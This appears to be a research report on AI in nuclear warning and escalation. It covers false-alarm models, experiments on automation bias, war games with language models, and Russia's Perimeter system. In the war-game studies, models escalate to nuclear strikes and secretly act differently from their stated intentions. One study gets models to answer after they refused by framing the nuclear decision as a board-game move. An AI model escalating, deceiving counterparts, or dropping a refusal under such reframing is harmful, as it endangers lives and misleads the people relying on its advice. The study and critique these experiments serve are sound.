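But the extra staff might be working under looser rules. Barrett and colleagues report that in a crisis NORAD needed a positive indication from only one kind of sensor for a high-confidence assessment. With the illustrative sensors, no longer requiring the second one would raise f from 0.0001 to 0.01, so the extra staff would have to catch 99 percent of false alarms to offset the change.

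AI could help officers resolve alarms in time. Barrett and colleagues assume that the chance of a false alarm remaining unresolved is e^(−w/y), where w is the time available, y is the average time needed to resolve an alarm, and e is about 2.718. If officers have six minutes and need three on average, about 14 percent of false alarms remain unresolved when time runs out. If an AI tool cuts the average to one and a half minutes, fewer than 2 percent do. Barrett and colleagues say that their formula is based more on mathematical reasoning than on data.

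Once forces are generated, with bombers dispersed and submarines at sea, a president who waits loses less if the alarm is real. Let P be the probability that the alarm is real, W the harm from waiting during a real attack, and F the harm from launching on a false alarm. Launching does less expected harm than waiting only if P is greater than F/(F + W), so generating forces raises this threshold by reducing W.

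Suppose F is four times W. The threshold is then 80 percent, so a president who believes an alarm is 91 percent likely to be real would launch. If dispersal cuts W to a quarter, the threshold rises to 94 percent, and the same president would wait. Waiting helps most when the 91 percent is wrong because two sensors shared an error, since the president then has a chance to discover the error.

No one can measure the harms of nuclear war this precisely, and the ratio of four is probably much too low, because launching on a false alarm would start a war that might otherwise never happen, while submarines could still retaliate if the US waited. If F is 100 times W, the threshold is already 99 percent before any forces disperse. The example shows only the direction of the effect, which is the same for any ratio.

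Bombers and submarines take hours or days to disperse, so tension may make a false alarm more believable before the forces are safe enough to make waiting easier. The first hours of an alert could therefore be more dangerous than the period after dispersal.

The two generals quoted by Common Dreams would avoid part of this problem by giving up launch on warning. They argue that neither country would need to rush weapons back onto alert in a crisis, because both already have forces designed to survive a first strike. The countries could still move forces in response to each other, but leaders would no longer face a deadline for launching during a false alarm.

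### How published estimates compare

Barrett and colleagues built the most detailed public model of this danger. They define inadvertent war as a country mistakenly concluding that it is under attack and launching what it believes is a counterattack. Their model combines false-alarm rates, the chance of a US-Russian crisis, the time available and the chance that leaders would launch. They ran it 10,000 times with different values for each.

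They estimated a median risk of 0.9 percent a year and a mean of 2 percent, with a 90 percent range of 0.02 to 7 percent. About half of the mean risk came from crises, even though under their assumptions the two countries are in crisis less than 0.2 percent of the time on average. This implies that the risk on a day of crisis is several hundred times the risk on an ordinary day.

This supports the claim that an alarm is much more dangerous in a crisis, but it doesn't settle how dangerous ordinary times are. The Bayes example suggests that officers should almost always dismiss an alarm in calm conditions, while Barrett and colleagues attribute half of the mean risk to calm periods. Part of the difference comes from how they estimated the chance that a leader would launch. They treated every probability as equally likely, then adjusted for the absence of any launch so far. That method gives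 an average chance of one in three after a single past case without a launch. They acknowledge that the method is better for producing a range than a best estimate. When they assumed no leader would launch in calm conditions, the median risk fell to 0.3 percent a year.

The study also tested two ways to reduce the risk. When both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders had more time and the estimated median fell from 0.9 to 0.3 percent. When both lowered their alert levels half of the time, without either being able to tell when the other had done so, it fell to 0.5 percent. The second result assumes that a false alarm could not cause a launch while forces were at lower readiness.

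Barrett and colleagues treated most of their variables as uncorrelated, which leaves out most of the AI effects described above. In their model, a false alarm does not cause a crisis, and a crisis does not make sensors produce more false alarms. A single AI tool could connect the two by misreading intelligence and sensor data in the same way. Adding this connection to the model would probably raise the estimated risk from crises, but AI that reduced false alarms or resolved them faster would lower it, so the net effect is uncertain.

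Geist and Lohn give no comparable probability. They drew on three workshops in 2017, each with 15 to 19 participants. The participants disagreed about whether AI should advise on nuclear escalation at all. Some thought nuclear war was too complex for AI to make much difference, others thought AI should have no part in these decisions, and a third group worried mainly that an enemy would deceive the AI. Geist and Lohn point out that human advisers have no more experience of nuclear war than an AI adviser would. They expect a proven system to eventually make fewer mistakes than people do, which would mean a lower f in the Bayes example. They worry that leaders will trust AI before then because it has succeeded at other tasks.

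None of the inputs that matter most is well known.

| Input | Best public evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of attack (p) | Expert guesses and a few past crises | Any way to measure it during a crisis |
| False-alarm rate (f) | US conference counts from 1977 to 1983 | Current rates, especially for AI tools in a crisis |
| Shared errors | Past computer faults | How often one AI tool would mislead several sources |
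| Weight given to the alert level | Blair's account of Cold War practice | Current NORAD and USSTRATCOM procedures |
| Strength of reactions (k) | A few Cold War alerts | How Russia and China would respond now |
| Chance that a leader launches | No known launch on a false alarm | How a leader would act on an alarm that seemed real |

NORAD has not released false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s, according to Barrett and colleagues. New figures would help researchers estimate f but would give them little evidence of how people behave when they believe an attack is likely. Shanahan says no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. He considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient.

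## Experiments on AI advice and escalation

Official pledges keep a person in charge of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The danger from AI advice therefore depends on what the software recommends and how people respond. Researchers have tested both, but almost always separately. Some measured how often people followed a machine's advice when it was wrong. Others had language models play leaders or advisers in fictional crises.

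### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgment. It can lead a person to act on a wrong alert, or fail to act because no alert came. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's output when it is right.

Deferring to automated systems and overriding them have both contributed to deaths. In 2003 an error in the automated tracking of Patriot air-defense missiles, together with a habit of deferring to the automatic settings, helped cause two accidents that killed three people. In 1988 the computer system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

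Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on the subject in a military setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024). They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little background relied on it too much, and this overreliance leveled off among those with the most. If officers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could leave them more prone to automation bias than no course.

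*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the same test, run in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to compare each aircraft's wings and tail with a guide. The advice was wrong about half the time. Except for the practice scores, the table covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice by eye.

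| Result | Cadets | Young civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias, possibly because of their training. The cadets changed 8.5 percent of their answers when told the adviser had undergone extensive testing and 4.6 percent when told testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference.

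The comparison has weaknesses. A practice score of 52 percent is about what guessing would produce with two possible answers, so many of the civilians had little reason to trust their own judgment. The gap remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but the civilians also took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and they came from nine countries.

Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row of the table as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. This conclusion is probably too strong. The number of trials in their analysis matches the number of easier rounds in which an AI gave any advice, so the row seems to include people who were right from the start and had nothing to change.

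The effect of time pressure is less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted pathology, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it led participants to give the AI's advice more weight, which appeared to make their errors more severe. However, AI help also seemed to reduce the general decline in performance under time pressure. Whether AI advice helps or harms a hurried officer might likewise depend on whether the advice is correct.

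People may also be less likely to question a very reliable tool. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A good missile-warning tool might be right for years before its first serious error. The cadets' 8.3 percent may therefore be too optimistic an estimate for an officer who has never seen the tool fail.

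None of these experiments tested serving missile-warning officers. Kahn and colleagues describe earlier surveys in which military participants trusted AI in principle but were conservative about how it should be used. People with three minutes to assess an attack may not treat AI the way they said they would in a survey.

### What makes a human check real

An officer who approves a machine's assessment adds little protection without independent evidence that could show the assessment is wrong. In the harder rounds of the aircraft test, the experimenters hid one of the identifying features, so participants could no longer verify the advice by eye. A warning officer whose two displays both depended on one AI tool would be in the same position. Raw sensor data or a call to the sensor site would be a better check. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov rejected a warning partly because he had no confirmation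 from ground radars, even though, as Horowitz and colleagues report, his computer had rated it at the "highest" confidence.

An explanation from the tool is a poor substitute for checking its output. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that the best designs make users verify the output themselves, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding.

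The officer also needs enough time to obtain the evidence. If calling a radar station takes two minutes and the assessment arrives one minute before the deadline, the officer can only approve or reject what is on the screen. Extra time helps little if the officer spends it rereading the same output.

Training exercises should include wrong advice that officers do not expect, so that instructors can tell whether officers check what the tool recommends. If the tool is right 1,000 times in a row, an officer who checks carefully and one who never checks can have the same record of agreement. By the 3/n rule used earlier for missile classifiers, an officer who catches all of 30 inserted errors probably misses fewer than one in ten. That is weak assurance for nuclear warning, but much better than a record of agreement.

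Finally, officers need the authority to refuse. In the false alarm of June 3, 1980, SAC's rules required its duty officer to alert the bomber crews even though NORAD had no sign of a launch, so better judgment would not have helped much. Kahn and colleagues warn that procedures could similarly require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy deserves. Any resulting error would then come from the procedure rather than the officer's bias.

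### Language models as national leaders

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for later experiments with language models. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), in each simulation one model played all eight invented countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human preferences.

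All five models escalated at first, even when the game began without a conflict. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones and that nuclear attacks were rare. GPT-4-Base escalated the most, and it gave "I just want to have peace in the world" as one reason for a full nuclear attack.

Newer models give more coherent reasons but are not reliably more restrained. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Each model took part 14 times, counting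 both sides when it played itself.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signaling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear strike or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Payne reports that 95 percent of the games included the use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited area. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the scale places threats against cities above limited strikes, so a model could go above the "limited strike" level without using a nuclear weapon. To simulate accidents, the game's rules also replaced nuclear-level actions with more extreme ones, with a probability of 5 to 15 percent. These replacements caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, and only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

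The lack of concessions is harder to dismiss. The models had eight ways to concede, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and never used any of them. Opponents also de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2 reached the limited-strike level in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The crises with deadlines also had different stories and stakes, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference. Still, a test without time pressure could have made GPT-5.2 look much safer than it was.

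The simulated accidents resemble a false warning in that the other side saw the action but did not know it was unintended. Models sometimes planned to benefit from appearing reckless rather than correct the mistake.

### Language models as advisers

Experiments in which an AI gives a single recommendation are closer to how a US commander would likely use an AI adviser than those in which it controls a country. Two single-recommendation experiments from 2026 produced very different results.

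*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on the last move of a ten-round game. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The prompt described the country's leaders as expecting to win, and it did not mention civilians or ethics. Each percentage in the table is the share of 30 English-language runs in which the model launched.

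| Model | Losing badly | Even | Winning easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |

The last column is the most troubling, because a country that was winning easily did not need to launch. But under the rules, launching guaranteed victory and carried no penalty.

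*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used more ordinary policy questions. International relations scholars wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In one, China has destroyed half of the US nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes, and the model must recommend a response. The options in the escalation scenarios were no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, for about 380,000 answers.

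Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and attacks together made up 8 percent of answers from Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, the lowest share, and 23 percent from Zhipu's GLM-4.7, the highest. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

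GPT-5.2 was tested in all three 2026 studies. It launched in at least 93 percent of runs in every version of Touchent's game, reached the limited-strike level in 64 percent of its appearances in Payne's, and recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study. The percentages measure different things, but the gap between them is too large for that to be the main reason. The rules and wording of the task clearly have a large effect, so no single rate can describe how readily a model recommends nuclear use.

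Asking the same question again often produced a different answer too. In the Jensen study, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 percent of escalation questions. For 24 percent, its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. A staff officer who asked only once would not know that the model might have given the opposite advice if asked again.

### How far prompts change the advice

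Elbaum and Panter argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because simple changes can make the models less aggressive. They repeated part of the Rivera experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Lowering its "temperature", which controls how random its output is, reduced the average escalation score by up to 48 percent. Asking the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted reduced the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear actions. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 percent.

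These effects are large for changes that are so easy to make, but they come from ten runs per setting with one model. The experiment also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. For nuclear warning, advice has to be accurate as well as restrained. A prompt that always favors de-escalation could lead a model to play down evidence of a real attack.

Prompts can also make a model more aggressive. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to the prompt saying that the country's survival was at stake and that some officials favored a strategic nuclear strike. The share of nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It did not change significantly for the other five models.

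Seemingly harmless changes, such as switching languages, can have larger effects. When Touchent asked questions in Japanese instead of English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 17 percent of even games instead of 93 percent, and never when it was winning easily. Four other models launched almost every time in either language. In a further test of the winning position, telling Sonnet to write all its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 percent, while telling it to use Japanese gave a rate of 37 percent. Neither instruction mentioned nuclear weapons or restraint.

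A military could keep the wording and settings of an approved tool constant and test that exact version. This would make its advice more predictable but not necessarily better. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers to the Jensen escalation questions and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of answers.

### Objections to the war games

The most obvious objection to these experiments is that they test models in games rather than in real deployments. Nobody is known to be planning to let a chatbot choose from a list that includes nuclear war, and a military tool would have its own instructions, documents and limits. Jensen and colleagues accept this and say that anyone deploying such a tool should test the complete system independently. They defend multiple-choice questions by arguing that military planners also prepare several courses of action for leaders to compare.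 Unlike a model answering those questions, though, a military staff can add an option. When the researchers repeated some escalation questions with "none of the above" as a choice, the models picked it 19 percent of the time, often to combine options or attach conditions.

A game's rules can also reward escalation. In Payne's game, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and threats against cities had their full effect only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. The high rates of nuclear use are therefore partly a response to these rules and are poor evidence of how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons to a real commander.

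Critics also say that role-play encourages dramatic behavior. Payne's prompts included a leader known for "dramatic gestures" and a crisis in which failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". Payne replies that role-play cannot fully explain the results, because the three models behaved very differently with the same prompts and kept their distinctive styles when they switched sides. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it does not show how any of them would behave with less dramatic prompts. The much lower rate of nuclear use in the Jensen study suggests that dramatic prompts and scoring have a large effect.

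Touchent's experience supports both sides of this argument. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game. The refusals show that a model can behave more cautiously outside a game. But the same models answered when the decision was presented as a game move, and military staffs use war games to prepare for real decisions.

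Another objection is that people also escalate in war games. Payne calls the models' nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but this compares players in a game with leaders who faced real consequences. A fair test would compare the models with people playing the same game.

There is little evidence comparing language models with human experts in a crisis. The studies by Jensen and colleagues, Payne, and Touchent had no human participants. The closest comparison comes from Lamparth and colleagues, who in 2024 gave national security experts and language models the same US-China crisis, without nuclear options. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive, but Lamparth and colleagues, as quoted by Touchent, make the weaker claim that the models' responses "can be more aggressive". The models were also older than those in the 2026 studies. It is therefore unknown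 whether current models are more willing than experts to use nuclear weapons.

### The missing experiment on alert levels

None of these experiments varied DEFCON or any other alert level, and it may be that no public experiment has. Payne's "First Strike" crisis comes closest. Each side is told that the other is preparing a massive nuclear attack and may launch within hours. But each side also faces a deadline and is told that hesitation means annihilation, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of a higher alert. In *Out of the Loop Again*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) studied reactions to threats of automated nuclear launch rather than to changes in alert level.

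An experiment to fill the gap could use serving or recently retired warning officers. Each would assess a series of simulated missile reports and state no, medium or high confidence that an attack was under way, as NORAD does. The researchers would keep the sensor data identical and randomly vary three things:

- the alert level, such as DEFCON 5 or DEFCON 2;
- the AI's advice, which would be right, wrong or absent;
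- the time available, such as three minutes or eight.

Officers could also spend some of their time requesting raw data or telephoning a sensor site. The researchers could therefore see whether a higher alert level makes officers check the AI's advice less, as well as whether it makes them believe it more.

Officers should sometimes believe a warning more at DEFCON 2, because an attack may really be more likely. The researchers would therefore need to vary the reason for the alert. In one version, new intelligence would have prompted it. In another, officials would have raised the level to tighten security at bases, as they did in 2001, which is not evidence of incoming missiles. In a third, the only reason would be an earlier report from the same AI tool. Officers who became more confident in the second or third version would be wrongly treating the alert as additional evidence of an attack.

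Suppose officers accept 8 percent of wrong AI warnings at DEFCON 5 and 16 percent at DEFCON 2. The experiment would need about 260 judgments of wrong warnings at each alert level to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. It would need more if each officer made several judgments, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

Testing language models would be much cheaper than testing officers. Jensen and colleagues have published their scenarios, so a researcher could add one sentence giving the alert level, leave everything else unchanged and ask each question many times. The results would show whether "DEFCON 2" alone makes a model recommend more forceful action. The experiment with officers would still be necessary to find out whether they would follow such a recommendation, though they would know that no missiles were coming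 and might act differently in a real crisis.

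## Automatic retaliation and the Russian Perimeter system

AI advice is useful only while someone with the authority to act on it is alive. A strike on a capital could kill a country's leaders before they ordered a response, which strategists call decapitation. One answer is automatic retaliation, in which a machine launches the surviving missiles, or passes the authority to launch them to someone else, once it loses contact with the leaders. The Soviet Union built such a system, called Perimeter or the "Dead Hand", and two American analysts have argued that the United States needs one too.

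### Two answers to decapitation

Both superpowers faced this danger. According to Blair (2014), the declassified American studies of it that the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained all concluded that a few Soviet weapons could kill the US leadership and destroy its means of sending launch orders. *Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack* (Burr, 2012) cites a report that a president could try to escape an attack or to command the forces, but not both.

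Soviet officials had similar fears. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull interviewed many of them for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), a Pentagon-funded study. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said he had firmly believed until the mid-1980s that the United States was willing to strike first. Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party defense official, thought the American Pershing II missiles in Europe could only be meant to strike the leadership in Moscow, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles.

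US presidents responded partly by giving some commanders conditional authority to launch. Blair writes that Soviet leaders refused because this went against a political culture of central control. Instead, they dug deep bunkers and automated part of their retaliation.

### How Perimeter reportedly works

The best-documented part of Perimeter is a set of command rockets in hardened silos. Once launched, they would transmit launch codes to the remaining nuclear missiles, so an order could get through even if an attack had destroyed the command centers and communications on the ground.

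The decision to launch the command rockets is harder to establish. The journalist Nicholas Thompson described it in a 2009 *Wired* article, which Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes. Combined with the summary in Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, the sequence is:

1. A high official switches the system on in a crisis. Until then it is mostly dormant.
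2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If they find one, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the leadership.
4. If it cannot, authority to launch passes to lower-level officers in a protected bunker.

David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, gave a similar account in an interview with Daily Kos (2009). He said duty officers in a buried globe work through a checklist of three conditions. Soviet leaders had considered full automation but chose to keep these officers as a "human firewall". If that is right, Perimeter automates the delegation of launch authority rather than the launch itself, so leaders who would not share this authority in advance could still hand it over at the last moment.

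### What is disputed

The main dispute is whether a fully automatic version ever entered service. Korobushin said in December 1992 that one was in place and that nobody would need "to push a button". Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, told Hines and colleagues that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger, but that the head of the General Staff had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Another general, Andrian Danilevich, said the Soviets had stopped work on automatic triggers because they were too dangerous and unreliable. In *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, Burr and Savranskaya (2009) point out that several of the officials interviewed nevertheless said the trigger was deployed.

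The most likely explanation is that the Soviet Union deployed the command rockets and some sensors but left the last step to people. This fits both Hoffman's and Danilevich's accounts, and it would explain why some officials remembered a working system and others a canceled one. But the evidence is weak because it consists mostly of recollections, and the records of the Korobushin and Surikov interviews are summaries from notes rather than transcripts.

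Sources also date the system differently. Korobushin said that a system able to order missile launches dated from 1977, though he may have meant only the command rockets. KPBS (2009) gives 1984 for Perimeter, and IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* gives 1985.

Perimeter probably still exists. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has described it as improved and working. In November 2020 President Putin told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control. The Moscow Times (2020) covered the meeting but cites other reports for its information about Perimeter. No public source shows whether Perimeter's current software uses AI.

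### Switching it on as a kind of alert

When an interviewer asked whether an earthquake could trigger the system, Korobushin answered that it was "not on" and would be activated only in a crisis. This is reassuring for ordinary times, but it also means that the simplest protection against a false trigger, keeping the system off, is absent when tension is highest.

Activating Perimeter is therefore a form of alert, but unlike dispersing bombers, it need not involve any movement that a satellite could see. According to The Independent, Blair said in 1993 that the system was activated by a coded instruction from the Kremlin to a bunker south of Moscow. American officials might not know that Russia had taken this step, or might wrongly suspect that it had.

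The reported conditions would also be easier to meet by mistake during a war. Conventional bombing or a cyberattack could cut the links to Moscow while the leaders were still alive. If a single nuclear weapon then exploded on Russian soil, even by accident, the duty officers would be the last check, and they would be unable to reach their leaders. This scenario is inferred from the published accounts, but RAND lists a false indication of attack from the Dead Hand as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war.

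There is a serious argument that Perimeter makes war less likely. A leader who knows that retaliation is certain can wait to see whether a warning is real, which is also the main benefit of being able to ride out an attack. Valery Yarynich and a source named Zheleznyakov, who both had inside knowledge, told Thompson that the system was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. Zheleznyakov said the aim was "to cool down all these hotheads", in a passage quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*.

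Korobushin's figures show why a leader might want that reassurance. Soviet radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed. If the leaders took ten minutes to decide, they would have less than three minutes to spare, because the order would take 13 seconds to reach the silos and the missiles would take 60 seconds to get ready. But Korobushin said that Soviet planners had built their command system around launching before the warheads landed, so it is not clear that Perimeter ever led anyone to plan on waiting.

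### The proposal for an American dead hand

*America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) argues that new Russian and Chinese weapons leave a president too little time to respond. It cites an estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile could strike six minutes after launch, and says stealthy cruise missiles might arrive with almost no warning. The article considers four remedies. Three are forces better able to survive a first strike, a policy of striking first on warning of an attack, and missiles placed close enough to adversaries to put them under the same time pressure. The fourth is an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved in advance, and direct the forces.

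Their follow-up five years later, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* in War on the Rocks, gives more detail. After taking office, a president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would remind the president of the chosen response that best matched the attack. In automatic mode, it would carry out that response itself. A president in a crisis could switch the system to automatic mode and tell the adversary.

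The manual mode has some merit. Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, so their first experience of responding to an attack would be a real one. Thinking through the options in peacetime would help them even without AI.

The American automatic mode would be more dangerous than Perimeter in one respect, because it would act on warning of incoming weapons, while Perimeter reportedly requires a nuclear explosion on Russian soil and a loss of contact with the leadership. False data like that of November 1979 could start a nuclear war if it reached an American system in automatic mode, but it could not by itself satisfy Perimeter's conditions.

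At the illustrative false-alarm rate used earlier, 0.01 percent an hour, the chance of at least one false alarm over a 13-day crisis is 1 − 0.9999³¹², or about 3 percent. If a tenth of each sensor's errors are common to both sensors, that chance rises to about 29 percent. In automatic mode, a false alarm leads to a launch that nobody can recall, rather than to the conference call that officers would hold.

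Lowther and McGiffin would reduce this risk by requiring several algorithms of different designs to agree, with a person deciding if they did not. This would catch a mistake in one algorithm, but not false data that all of them received. It would also leave the hardest cases to a person who, by Lowther and McGiffin's own argument, has too little time.

### Does the United States need one?

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replies that the new Russian weapons have not changed the basic situation. Russia's Avangard glider is hard to track, but over a long distance it is slower than an ordinary missile and so gives leaders more time. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo cannot reach USSTRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real threat, but they have been one for decades.

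O'Brien also doubts that software could cope with the incomplete and false data it would receive in a nuclear crisis. Lowther and McGiffin mention a program that became the world's best player of the board game Go, but a Go player can always see where the pieces are. In a nuclear crisis, an adversary would feed false data to American sensors, then destroy some of them once fighting began. AI has improved greatly since 2019, but better reasoning cannot recover data from a satellite that no longer works.

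Submarines that survive an attack, the usual answer to the fear of decapitation, would still need an order to retaliate. Airborne command posts and the line of presidential succession are meant to supply it. O'Brien suggests adding more mobile command posts, restoring air-to-air refueling to the president's aircraft, or giving submarine captains a "letter of last resort", the sealed instructions that British prime ministers write in case an attack destroys the government. A letter would leave the decision to a person with time to find out what had happened. But American crews now receive their unlocking codes with the launch order. To act on a letter, they would need to carry the codes at sea, which would weaken the protection against unauthorized use.

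In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* (2026), former US official Chris McGuire argues that Russia has a use for automation that the United States lacks. He says Russia has a less professional military and does not trust its people to carry out a launch order. In his view, the United States is confident that its crews would obey and has planned extensively for decapitation, so removing the human decision from US launches would add a large risk for little benefit.

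McGuire is probably right about the difference in need, but Blair's explanation for it, that Soviet leaders would not share authority in advance, fits the reported design better than distrust of the crews does. If the leaders had feared that their officers would refuse to launch, it would have been odd to give duty officers the last step. Geography mattered too. Burr and Savranskaya report that the Soviet Union could not easily deploy submarines, and Surikov said that well-informed officials did not believe Soviet forces could ride out an attack and respond effectively.

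The American advantage may not last. McGuire thinks the United States cannot assume its submarines will stay hidden from AI-assisted sensors over the next five to ten years. Vaddi does not think a breakthrough in detecting them is close.

### An experiment on automated threats

Automation might also appeal to a government that wants to frighten an opponent. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that handing the decision to a computer makes the threat more believable, much as a driver in a game of chicken can win by throwing the steering wheel out the window.

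They tested this in three survey experiments. The first also appears in their preprint, *Out of the Loop Again*. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. Putin keeps control of the decision in one version, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect such an attack.

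The table shows how automation changed the answers.

| | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 members of parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant difference (about 39% in both versions) |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Down; strong opposition to defying it rose from 10.9% to 20% | Down, but not significantly | Down about 9 points |
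| Expected chance of accidental nuclear use | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant difference |

The public found automated threats more credible in both surveys, but only the first gives clear evidence that this made people more likely to back down. The politicians were more likely to back down from an automated threat even though they did not find it more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought it easier to justify retreating from a machine. Either explanation could be true, and they had already mentioned the second in their theory. But the theory's main mechanism was greater credibility, which the politicians' answers did not show. Each politician also read both versions, which made the contrast easy to notice.

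The effect was also limited. In the first survey, 42 to 47 percent of the public still supported defying Putin.

### When automation makes a threat believable

An automated system can convince an opponent that a leader could not hold back retaliation only if the opponent knows about the system, but the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (The Dish, 2009) quotes Thompson's explanation that Moscow feared the United States would find a way to disable it, and that the Soviets had built it partly to deter themselves. That second purpose required only that Soviet leaders know about it. Lowther and McGiffin write that Washington learned of Perimeter and signaled that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership. But when Thompson described the system to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey said he hoped the Soviets had been "more sensible than that",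 according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. That is a strange response if the system had already influenced American policy.

The opponent must also believe that the system is on. In the experiments, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that it was, which would be very difficult in reality. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that some doubt is acceptable as long as the opponent thinks the system might be on. But doubt would presumably make the effect smaller. If people saw only a one-in-four chance that the system was on, and the effect shrank in proportion, the 12-point increase in credibility would fall to about 3 points.

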